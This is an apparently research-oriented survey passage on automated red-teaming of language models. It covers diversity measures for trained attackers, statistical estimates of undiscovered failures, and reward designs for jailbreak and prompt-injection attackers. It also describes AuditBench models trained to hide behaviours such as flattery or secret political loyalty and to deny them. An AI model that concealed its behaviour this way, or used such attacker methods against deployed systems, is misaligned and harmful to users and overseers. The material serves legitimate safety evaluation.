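The best recent support for a diversity score comes from outside red-teaming. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared automatic rankings of idea proposals with the majority view of human annotators. The Vendi score matched the majority view 87% of the time, more often than the other measures tested. But the annotators had confirmed that all the proposals were coherent and on topic, and an attacker's output isn't always.

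*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of content were more reliable than word-overlap measures such as self-BLEU. But it used a language model's ratings as the standard, and earlier work had found only moderate agreement between such ratings and people's. The paper also argues that a good measure shouldn't reward shuffled words or nonsense. This matters for red-teaming because attackers can learn to produce gibberish during training. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *RedRFT* that earlier red-teaming studies hadn't filtered out gibberish. Those studies had also scored each attack against a growing record of past attacks, so early and late scores weren't comparable. Zheng and colleagues recalculate all the scores against the final record.

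*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a measure tied more directly to human judgement. The measure counts distinct outputs using a classifier trained on human labels to judge whether two texts serve the same purpose. For red-teaming, the labels could record whether the same fix blocks both attacks, which is closer to the definition of a failure mode than any distance between texts.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested whether automatic measures could distinguish sets of replies with similar content from sets with different content. Crowd workers wrote both kinds of set in varied words. Red-teamers could run the same test on sets of variously worded attacks that use either one tactic or several, to learn which existing diversity scores work for attacks.

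Evidence that diversity scores help find failures is mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) selected test inputs that differed from one another and measured how many failures they revealed. Diverse selection looked promising overall, but its performance varied widely between tasks. On strings of parentheses, a distance based on file compression did better than embeddings, perhaps because embeddings represent such inputs poorly. Embeddings could have the same problem with attacks hidden in unusual encodings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that a wide spread of embeddings doesn't necessarily mean a variety of attack styles or risk categories.

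None of these studies checked whether a fall in a diversity score predicts which failures a trained attacker will miss. Until someone does, it is still important to have a person read the attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved both self-BLEU and embedding distance, but when they read samples, they saw much the same strategy.

### Which measures give an early warning

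Tava's co-trained run in the follow-up study gives a rough order of events.

| Sign of narrowing | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks are closer together than all attacks | Pass 1 onwards |
| The most common opening receives more credit than other attacks | Passes 9 to 14 |
| ADR falls below 0.75 | Pass 16 |
| One opening accounts for over 80% of attacks | Passes 21 to 24 |
| Three-word distance falls clearly | Not within 24 passes |

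The first sign was present from the start but hardly changed, so it is not very informative. It suggests that training will push towards narrower attacks, but not when the effect will become large. The training credit is more useful because it needs no extra computation and favoured the common opening while ADR was still 0.89. But with a fixed target, ADR fell below 0.75 at pass 10, and the credit gap that Tava reports appeared only at pass 16. In that run, the share of the most common opening would have been a better warning, since it was already 26% after the first pass.

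ADR is too noisy to give a reliable early warning. Across the three earlier runs, its standard deviation was 0.30 in the first two updates, 0.16 in the next six, and 0.03 in the last four, so an early drop of a quarter could easily be chance. The success rate gives no warning. By pass 8 of the co-trained run, the attacker could break 92% of the test requests within eight attempts, and ADR was still above 1.

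### What to report beside the success rate

A small set of figures would cover most of these gaps:

- **Distinct successful tactics.** Report how many tactics produced at least one confirmed failure in a fixed number of attacks, and the largest tactic's share of all attacks. The labels should come from people or from a model other than the one that calculates embedding distances.
- **ADR matched for length.** Report it with two encoders, one for meaning and one for style, and with the results of several training runs.
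- **The share of the most common opening.** Calculate it after every pass, because it is cheap and uses all the attacks.
- **A blind reading.** Ask people to sort a random sample of attacks by tactic without telling them which attacker or training pass each came from.

A developer who also rewards the attacker for variety should keep at least one of these measures out of the reward. Otherwise, the attacker could learn to raise the score without making its attacks more varied, as may have happened with Beutel and colleagues' curiosity baseline.

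## Estimating the failures not yet found

A diversity score describes attacks that already exist. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how many failures remain and how likely people are to run into them. Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a limited sample to estimate how many species live in a forest, and software testers have borrowed their methods. These methods use what a sampler has found to predict what the same sampler would find next, so they are less reliable when training keeps changing the sampler.

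### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 independent attacks that together expose 40 types of failure, and 12 of those types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack exposes a new type is the number of types that appear once divided by the number of attacks, or 12/1,000 = 1.2%. Attacks that don't work count towards the 1,000 but belong to no type.

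This works because a new attack comes from the same source as the 1,000 already tried. If one of those is picked at random, the chance that it exposed a type none of the other 999 did is 12 in 1,000, because only the 12 single sightings did so. A new attack should have about the same chance of exposing a type that those 999 did not.

On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* for *n* attacks, but a single sample can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

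1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

With 1,000 attacks and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out only values above about 17%. The margin is this wide because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. If the number of failures seen exactly once varies like a Poisson count, a count of 12 is consistent with an average anywhere from 6 to 21, which suggests a range of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%.

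Using a better estimator than Good–Turing helps only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a search algorithm to find estimators whose mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's.

The number of undiscovered types is harder to estimate than the chance of meeting one. A common estimator, Chao1, adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of types found, where *f*₁ types appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice. If six types appeared twice in the example, alongside the 12 that appeared once, Chao1 adds 144/12 = 12, for a total of 52. This total is better treated as a minimum, because no sample can rule out thousands of types that are each too rare to show up.

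Both estimates also depend on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied them to text from language models, grouping items by shared words. With the finest grouping, nearly every item was its own type, and the estimated chance of seeing something new stayed near 100%. If an attacker kept rewording one story, this grouping would suggest that it could produce new types endlessly, while counting all fiction as one type would suggest that it had almost none left to find.

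### When the attacker changes

The 1.2% applies only to the attacker that wrote the 1,000 attacks. It estimates the share of that attacker's distribution, *q*, that falls on undiscovered failure types. The risk in use depends on the share of the usage distribution, *p*, that falls on those types.

Narrowing can therefore lower the estimate while more failures go unseen. Suppose a target has 20 rare failure types, and training makes the attacker 50 times less likely to hit each of them. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 attacks before and after training, assuming that every other type is common enough to appear many times.

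| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that an attack hits a given rare type | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Single sightings | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Rare types missed, out of 20 | 12.1 | 19.8 |

The estimate is accurate in both columns. After narrowing, this attacker has only a 0.02% chance of finding a new failure with its next attack, but that doesn't show that the target has few failures left.

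In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) make the same distinction for any loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and the model retrains on them. Good–Turing estimates how much of the current model's output one batch has missed, but not how likely the model is to make a valid discovery that is new to the loop.

They also prove that such a loop may never find some outputs, however long it runs. If an accepted output keeps scoring higher than an undiscovered one by at least a fixed margin, its advantage compounds, as it does in repeated refitting to successes. The expected number of times the loop will ever generate the undiscovered output is then finite.

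For example, an attacker that makes 1,536 attacks per pass might initially hit a certain failure type once in 10,000 attacks. If that probability never changed, the attacker would have a 97% chance of finding the type within 24 passes. If the probability halved after every pass, the attacker would have about a 74% chance of never finding it. The theorem describes an idealised update and assumes that the margin persists, so it shows that lock-in can happen but not how often.

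Judge errors can push the estimate the other way. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that a fixed rate of false alarms matters more as real discoveries become rarer. Suppose half the target's replies are harmless, the judge wrongly flags 1% of those, and 0.5% of attacks expose a new type of failure. Half of the apparent discoveries are then false. Many of the false ones would probably look like one-off failures, which would inflate the count of types seen only once.

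A developer can partly check for narrowing by running a frozen copy of the untrained attacker on the same target, then calculating the share of its attacks that expose failure types the trained attacker hasn't recorded. This share directly measures some of what training has made the attacker unlikely to find. The check can't reveal failures that neither attacker tends to find.

### Species discovery in software testing

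Fuzzers test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the program's code as a species. Testers can use this approach to estimate an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a bug, even when a fuzzer has found none. If triggering a bug counts as new behaviour, that chance can't exceed the chance that the input does something new, which testers can estimate from the number of paths seen only once.

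Böhme tested the idea on six open-source programs, fuzzing them for a total of 8.2 months with a popular tool called AFL. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on, even though AFL learns from its earlier inputs.

If a target resists almost every attack, red-teamers could use the same approach but count kinds of reply instead of kinds of failure. The bound would hold only if the categories were fine enough that any new failure fell into a category not yet seen.

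In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk when the sampler learns during the run. They studied fuzzers that use information about which code each input reached to guide later inputs. The chance of finding a particular error then rises during the run, an effect they call adaptive bias. An engineer who trusted the estimators could stop far too early, since reaching an acceptable level of risk might take a run orders of magnitude longer.

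If an attacker is trained on its successes, early estimates of what it will find could be too low for some failures and too high for others. Training makes the attacker more likely to find failures that resemble its past successes, so early estimates understate how many of those it will find. It also makes the attacker less likely to find other kinds of failures, so early estimates overstate how many of those it will find.

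*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan, with no results yet, to test a proposed rule for when estimates become trustworthy. According to the rule, adaptive bias has mostly faded once the number of code elements seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. The study will compare guided fuzzers with unguided ones, and will also use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. The rule looks risky for red-teaming, because an attacker that has stopped exploring may see no failure types exactly once and none exactly twice, which would satisfy the rule.

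One test can also reveal several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test follows a long, unexplored path. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing divides that number by the 100 tests and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. Three do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction would suit red-teaming when each attack carries several labels, such as a tactic, a language and a type of harm.

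### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the Good–Turing formula to users instead of a fuzzer. If users encounter defects *n* times during a beta test, and *s* of those defects appear only once, the paper proposes *s*/*n* as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect the test missed. Because the sample comes from users, the result reflects *p* instead of *q*, and nobody has to specify *p*.

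The bound holds only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects, where each encounter involves one defect chosen at random.

| Encounters in the test | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The last row looks more reassuring than it should because, after 100 encounters, about 89% of samples had found all 20 defects. The true remaining risk in those samples was zero, so the estimate could not be too low. The other samples had each missed at least one defect, so their true risk was at least 5%. An estimate that high would require five defects seen exactly once, and the average was less than one. The estimate was therefore too low in practically all of these samples.

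The method also makes several assumptions:

- Encounters are independent draws from the population that will use the released product.
- The records show how many users met each defect. Public bug lists usually don't, because most defects get one entry however many people they affect.
- The product doesn't change. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no special treatment, since no more users can reach the hidden one than reach the one in front. But if testers have already found the front defect many times, it adds nothing to *s*, and repairing it could expose many users to the one behind.
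- All defects count equally, however serious they are.

A language model's beta test with automatic logging might meet these conditions for accidental failures, but it wouldn't for deliberate attacks. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, many people can copy it, so a failure that almost nobody met during the test can quickly become common.

### Overlap between two attackers

Capture–recapture estimates the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have long estimated the total number of defects in the same way, from the overlap between independent inspectors' findings.

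Suppose one attacker finds 30 failure types, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first attacker has found 18 of the second's 24 types, or 75%. If it has also found 75% of all types, the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the attackers have found 36 types, so about four remain. The usual standard error is about three types, but it covers only chance variation.

The calculation assumes that the second attacker is equally likely to find a failure type whether or not the first found it. This assumption fails when both attackers have the same bias. If the target has 100 failure types and neither attacker can find 60 of them, the overlap reflects only the other 40. The estimate is still 40, but the attackers have missed 64 types rather than the four that the estimate implies.

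This is a realistic worry for attackers built from the same model. Tava's attackers and the largest one trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues all started from Qwen2.5-14B and came to rely on fiction. Such attackers would probably find many of the same failures, which would make the total number of failures look small and the search look nearly complete.

Attackers that specialise in different failures make the estimate too high. If the overlap in the example were 9 types instead of 18, the estimate would double to 80. A human team and a trained attacker would probably share fewer biases than two copies of one model, but types that are hard for everyone to find would still make the estimate too low.

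### Why weight diagnostics miss unvisited regions

Developers who use importance weights have two standard warnings of an unreliable estimate. The first is a low effective sample size, which means that a few draws carry most of the total weight. The second is a high Pareto-*k*, which is found by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and measures how heavy the tail is. If *k* is above 0.5, the fitted tail has infinite variance, and statisticians often treat values above about 0.7 as unsafe.

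Pareto-*k* can sometimes reveal a problem beyond the sample, because the curve extrapolates any steady growth in the weights towards the edge of the explored region. But Pareto-*k* and effective sample size both use only the weights of existing draws, so neither can detect a separate region that has produced none. In the earlier example with failure regions A and B, most runs missed B and still had an excellent effective sample size. Their failing draws all had equal weights, so Pareto-*k* would not have shown a heavy tail either.

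One check can in principle reveal missing regions. If *p* and *q* are both proper probability distributions and *q* covers every region that *p* does, the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) should average exactly one over all draws, not just the failures. Missing B in that example lowers the expected average by 0.001. But with 10,000 draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.1, which is a hundred times larger than the shortfall, so the check would not detect it.

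### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A target can fail rarely in two ways. It may give a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries to the same request, or it may fail every time on an input that almost nobody sends. The first case is a small *s*(*x*) for a particular *x*, and the second is a small *p*(*x*). Researchers have studied the two cases separately, and a method for one doesn't solve the other.

#### One request, many replies

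In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors, because one false alarm among 10,000 replies is enough to count a request as unsafe.

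Sampling 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each target by adding a refusal-reducing vector to its internal activations. The proposal distribution mixes this version's probabilities with the original target's at every token, and can switch entirely to the target after a set number of tokens. They chose the mixture and the other settings using 10% of the requests, then applied importance weights to the sampled replies.

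With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful replies. When the true rate is one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as a reference contain no harmful reply 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests where this happened, so the remaining reference estimates at that rate are more than 50% too high on average.

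Mixing at every token also protects less than the defensive mixtures described earlier. Drawing half of all complete replies from the target would cap the weights at 2, but mixing half and half at each token only caps each token's factor at 2. These factors multiply, so the cap for a 20-token reply is about a million. The support condition still holds, but a few very large weights remain possible. Switching to the target early helps, because tokens after the switch don't affect the weight.

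An accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply from Phi-4, but one of its reworded versions had a 19% chance.

Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts. The experiment therefore tests prediction within a known distribution, and a kind of attack missing from the 30% would usually be missing from the 70% as well.

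#### Many inputs, one reply each

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare inputs in a much simpler setting. Wu and Hilton used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random Spanish words. They estimated how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 model calls.

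Two methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the token and correcting for the bias this introduced. The best alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), used ordinary inputs with no search. It split the model's internal activations on each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of those would produce the token.

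Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it usually fails if the search can't find a single input that triggers the target output, so it is vulnerable to the same blind spots as a red-teaming attacker. QLD can give an estimate without finding an example, as long as the two parts are roughly independent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited this test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have, because their scoring rule is undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu's rule handles zeros directly and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

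This choice changed which method came first. Parulekar and Liu's method moves a population of activations towards the rare event in stages, copying the closest ones and dropping the rest, much like a particle filter. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's original rule, for example, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high. A method that tends to overestimate may be better for release decisions.

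These methods are still far from practical red-teaming. They predict a single token from a tiny model, and the inputs come from a distribution that the researchers wrote down. An estimate based on activations also doesn't give the developer a failing input to examine or fix.

### Planting known failures

The most direct way to find out what an attacker misses is to plant failures in a target, hide them from whoever runs the attacker, and count how many the attacker finds. Because the planted failures are known, the result doesn't depend on extrapolating from the attacker's own samples.

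The largest test of this kind evaluates auditors, which investigate a model for hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

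The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied text openings for the target to continue. Another tool, Petri, runs its own test conversations from a standard list of scenarios. Giving the agent summaries of these conversations made it slightly worse overall but much better at finding one behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's summaries |
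|---|---:|---:|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The overall rates differ by less than five percentage points, but they don't show that each approach often missed something the other usually found. Measuring this required planted behaviours.

Recovery rates also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations. A score on planted failures therefore doesn't directly measure the share of natural failures an attacker finds.

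Researchers also need to check that models show the failures planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor that found nothing in the other six might have been correct.

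An alternative is to use real failures from the past. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI code reviewers on flaws that a company had already found and fixed in its own software, because artificial flaws may not resemble the ones reviewers will meet. A red-teaming version could use an old model whose weaknesses people discovered after its release. This test would be more realistic, but it would leave out failures that nobody has found.

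No one seems to have published a test of this kind on an attacker trained on its own successes, before and after its range of attacks narrowed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that red-teaming techniques often missed bugs in earlier tests, but that doesn't show whether training an attacker on its successes makes it miss more.

Such a test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant 40 failures that respond to different tactics, confirm that each one works, and give the attacker the same number of attempts before and after training. They should include some failures that the untrained attacker finds easily and others it rarely finds. If they planted the failures before training, they could see whether the attacker finds one and later abandons it, but the failures might influence what the attacker learns. Planting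 them after training would avoid that influence.

A test of this size would be informative if researchers compared the two lists of finds failure by failure. If the attacker missed 12 planted failures after training that it had found before, and found only two that it had previously missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. Researchers would still need to repeat the training with several random seeds, because one attacker might lose a particular tactic by accident.

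## Remedies that change the attacker's reward

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by trying a new kind of attack once it has one that works. Developers have tried to fix this by adding a reward for novelty, by training the attacker to spread its attacks in proportion to their scores, and by removing the reward for failures it has already found. Each has produced more varied attacks in some tests, but the attacker still learns only from the attacks it writes and the judge's verdicts on them.

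### Adding a reward for novelty

An attacker can stay random and still keep drawing the same few successful attacks, because neither the judge's score nor the KL penalty favours anything new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore gave attack *x* the reward

*r*(*x*) − β log[*q*(*x*)/*q*₀(*x*)] − λ₀ log *q*(*x*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*)

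The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty, and the third is an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable text. *B*₁ falls as the attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and *B*₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The λs weight the terms. Each repetition makes an attack less novel, so the most rewarding attack should keep changing.

In the first test, attacker and target were both GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it offensively. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained without the novelty terms, and its attacks were more varied. Against targets trained to follow instructions, its attacks were both more varied and more successful. But these scores cover every attack written during training, so an attacker that moved from one narrow pattern to the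 next would score well even if each batch contained only one pattern. Training this way is still useful for collecting failures, but the finished attacker may produce only a narrow range of attacks.

Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker this way against Llama-2-7b-chat, its prompts were very varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.85, but none worked. Hong and colleagues had drawn toxic replies from a Llama 2 model, though with a different classifier as the judge. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 attacks from each of several attackers and grouped the successful ones by similarity. Adding curiosity to plain reinforcement learning raised the number of groups from 3 to 4 and cut the success rate from 92% to 37%.

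The failures against resistant targets may occur because the reward is a sum of terms, which lets an attack get a high reward for being new even if it doesn't work. When nearly every attack fails, the success term is close to zero for all of them, and the attacker learns which attacks to prefer only from the other terms.

#### Why the novelty reward fades

The embedding term also weakens as training goes on. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025; first released in 2024) showed that comparing each attack with the average of all earlier ones lets an attacker repeat an outlier with almost no penalty.

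Suppose the history holds 10,000 attacks, and an odd new attack has an average similarity of 0.2 to them (the numbers are invented). Adding 100 exact copies of it raises that average only to 0.21. If ordinary new attacks have an average similarity of 0.5, the attacker could write about 6,000 copies before the odd attack scored as badly as an ordinary one.

Zhao and colleagues compare each attack only with its *k* nearest neighbours in the history:

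*B*(*x*) = −(1/*k*) Σ cos(*e*ₓ, *e*ᵢ)

where the sum covers those *k* attacks. If *k* is ten, the outlier's similarity reaches 1, the maximum, after ten copies. This fixes the repetition, but it doesn't make embedding distance a better measure of tactics. An attacker can still earn the reward by changing the topic.

#### A success threshold

*DiveR-CT* also stops treating the judge's score as something to maximise. Zhao and colleagues argue that a score of 0.96 is hardly better than 0.83, since the judge is imperfect and both attacks expose a failure. Their attacker maximises novelty on condition that the average score stays above a threshold *d*, with a similar condition to keep the text readable. Training turns the success condition into the reward

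novelty + λ(*r*(*x*) − *d*)

and adjusts λ as it goes. The weight rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls once the score is above it.

An adjustable weight is easier to control than a fixed one. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the fixed weights of curiosity-driven red-teaming made the success rate fall drastically, while the adjustable weight let Zhao and colleagues aim for a chosen success rate. They also found that emphasising success more made the attacker more likely to over-optimise, raising the judge's score without causing more real harm.

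Even with the threshold, some successful attacks earn more reward than others. If novelty and success conflict, the best attacker only just meets the threshold and λ stays above zero, so an attack scoring 0.96 still earns more than one scoring 0.83. The threshold also applies to the average score, so an attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 by making 70% of its attacks near-certain successes of one kind and the other 30% novel failures. A developer should therefore measure variety among the successes alone.

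#### Multiplying success by novelty

Beutel and colleagues avoided the problem with sums by multiplying the parts of the reward:

*R* = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity

A completely new attack that fails scores 0 for success and 1 for novelty. A near-copy of a working attack might score 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, both attacks get 1. If it is the product, they get 0 and 0.09, while an attack that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

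Their attacker writes a sequence of attacks on one goal, five in training and ten in testing, and sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. The novelty of each later attack is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier one in the sequence. The full version compares only the part of the embedding that reflects style. The first attack in each sequence has to stay fairly close to an untested example written for that goal. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, this requirement keeps attacks on different goals dissimilar.

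In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues published results from attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. The table compares their prompt-injection results with the jailbreak results given earlier, and adds the attacker that writes single attacks. Diversity here means overall diversity, not diversity of style. There are no prompt-injection figures for plain reinforcement learning or curiosity because both need a general judge, and whether an injected instruction worked depends on the specific instruction.

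| Attacker | Jailbreak success (%) | Jailbreak diversity | Injection success (%) | Injection diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, with one example | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Curiosity | 69 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attack | 89 | 0.11 | 32 | 0.21 |
| Multi-step, overall novelty | 86 | 0.15 | 42 | 0.20 |
| Multi-step, novelty of style | 79 | 0.14 | 35 | 0.20 |

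On prompt injections, even the attacker that wrote single attacks kept nearly all of the untrained attacker's diversity. The goals were very different from one another, such as adding a link or answering in a certain style, and the reward depended on achieving the assigned one. On jailbreaks, the success score was the average of a goal-specific judge's score and a general unsafe-text classifier's score. An attacker could get half the maximum score for any unsafe reply, so it largely ignored its goals. Multiplying the two scores might have prevented this, but it would also have made early successes rarer.

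The goal-specific rewards therefore probably preserved variety on injections because the attacker couldn't earn anything without them. In an extra jailbreak experiment with one run per version, rewarding closeness to the example raised diversity substantially, but the goal-specific judge alone did not.

The injection attackers differ in a way that overall diversity doesn't show, because much of that diversity comes from the goals. When the single-attack version tried ten times on one goal, it wrote mostly the same text each time. The multi-step attackers' attempts became more varied over the sequence. The multi-step attacker rewarded for style had the highest style diversity of the trained attackers, at 0.62 compared with 0.50 and 0.56 for the others.

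#### Training for novelty first

Another way to stop diversity and attack success from competing is to train for them in turn. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) first train an attacker only to write prompts that differ from one another, then have a second model paraphrase the best ones. Next they train for attack success, using the less common direction of the KL penalty and gradually relaxing it.

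They trained every method they compared on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was also the target. Their attacker had a self-BLEU of 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the next best, and slightly higher toxicity, at 0.65 against 0.61. Curiosity-driven red-teaming did worst, with a self-BLEU of 0.47 and a toxicity of 0.16.

The large gain in variety is hard to interpret because both diversity measures in this comparison count shared or repeated words, which a paraphrasing step changes directly. The results don't show whether the attacks used more tactics.

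#### Variety from the instructions

In April 2026, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tested a diversity reward on an attacker whose prompts were already varied. A larger model had written many specific versions of each goal and many ways to disguise a request, and each prompt included some of these. The paper then tested the attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, on goals it hadn't trained on.

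Without a diversity reward, the checkpoint chosen on validation data succeeded on 29% of attempts at unfamiliar goals, compared with 21% for the untrained model. More successful checkpoints tended to produce more varied attacks, though the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than theirs. In some settings, adding a diversity reward raised both variety and success on unfamiliar goals. In others, training became unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

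A novelty reward is therefore not a safe default, even when it helps on average. A developer needs several runs with it and several without, and should compare them on goals kept out of training.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Reinforcement learning moves probability towards whatever scores best. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead aims to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Researchers first used such networks for tasks like designing molecules, where they want many good candidates. Lee and colleagues applied them to red-teaming in 2024, with the reward

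*R*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)^(1/β) · *q*₀(*x*)^(1/γ)

Here *g*(*x*) is the geometric mean of the judge's scores over several replies, and *q*₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability of writing the attack, which keeps the text natural. The settings β and γ sharpen or flatten the differences between attacks in these two terms.

If role-play attacks score 0.3 and translation attacks 0.2, and the starting model writes both equally often, the target odds of role-play to translation are 1.5 to 1 when β is 1 and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, when β is 0.1. With γ at 1, this target is also the optimum under a KL penalty if the attacker's reward is the logarithm of the judge's score. It also matches the mix that repeated refitting reaches after 1/β rounds. A GFlowNet's target is therefore no more varied than a suitable KL penalty would allow, but training approaches it differently.

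#### Trajectory balance

For the probabilities to sum to one, the attacker has to write *x* with probability *R*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z*, the partition function, is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Lee and colleagues train the attacker to minimise the trajectory balance loss:

(log *Z* + log *q*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

This is zero for every attack only when *q*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. The size of each update is proportional to the expression in brackets, which measures how far an attack's probability is above or below this target.

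Suppose an attack should make up 1% of the output. If the attacker writes it one time in a million, the expression is −9.2, and the update strongly raises its probability. If the attacker writes it 2% of the time, the expression is +0.7, and the update lowers its probability, even though the attack works. Training only for success would keep raising that probability as long as the attack did better than average. Trajectory balance therefore counteracts the compounding, much as importance weights do, but more gently because it uses logarithms.

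Training can also reuse old attacks. Lee and colleagues drew about half of their training attacks from a store of earlier ones and sampled the rest from the current attacker, sometimes at a higher or lower temperature. A rare success can therefore influence many updates, whereas in the loop Tava studied, it affects only the pass in which it appears.

#### Refitting to stored attacks

On its own, the GFlowNet was hard to tune. Depending on β, it produced either effective attacks with little variety or varied attacks that seldom worked. Against Gemma-2b-it, only 12% of its attacks succeeded.

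Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on every prompt from training that exceeded set thresholds for naturalness and the judge's score. The success rate against Gemma rose to 85%. The second-stage attacker balanced success and variety well across values of β from 0.01 to 1.

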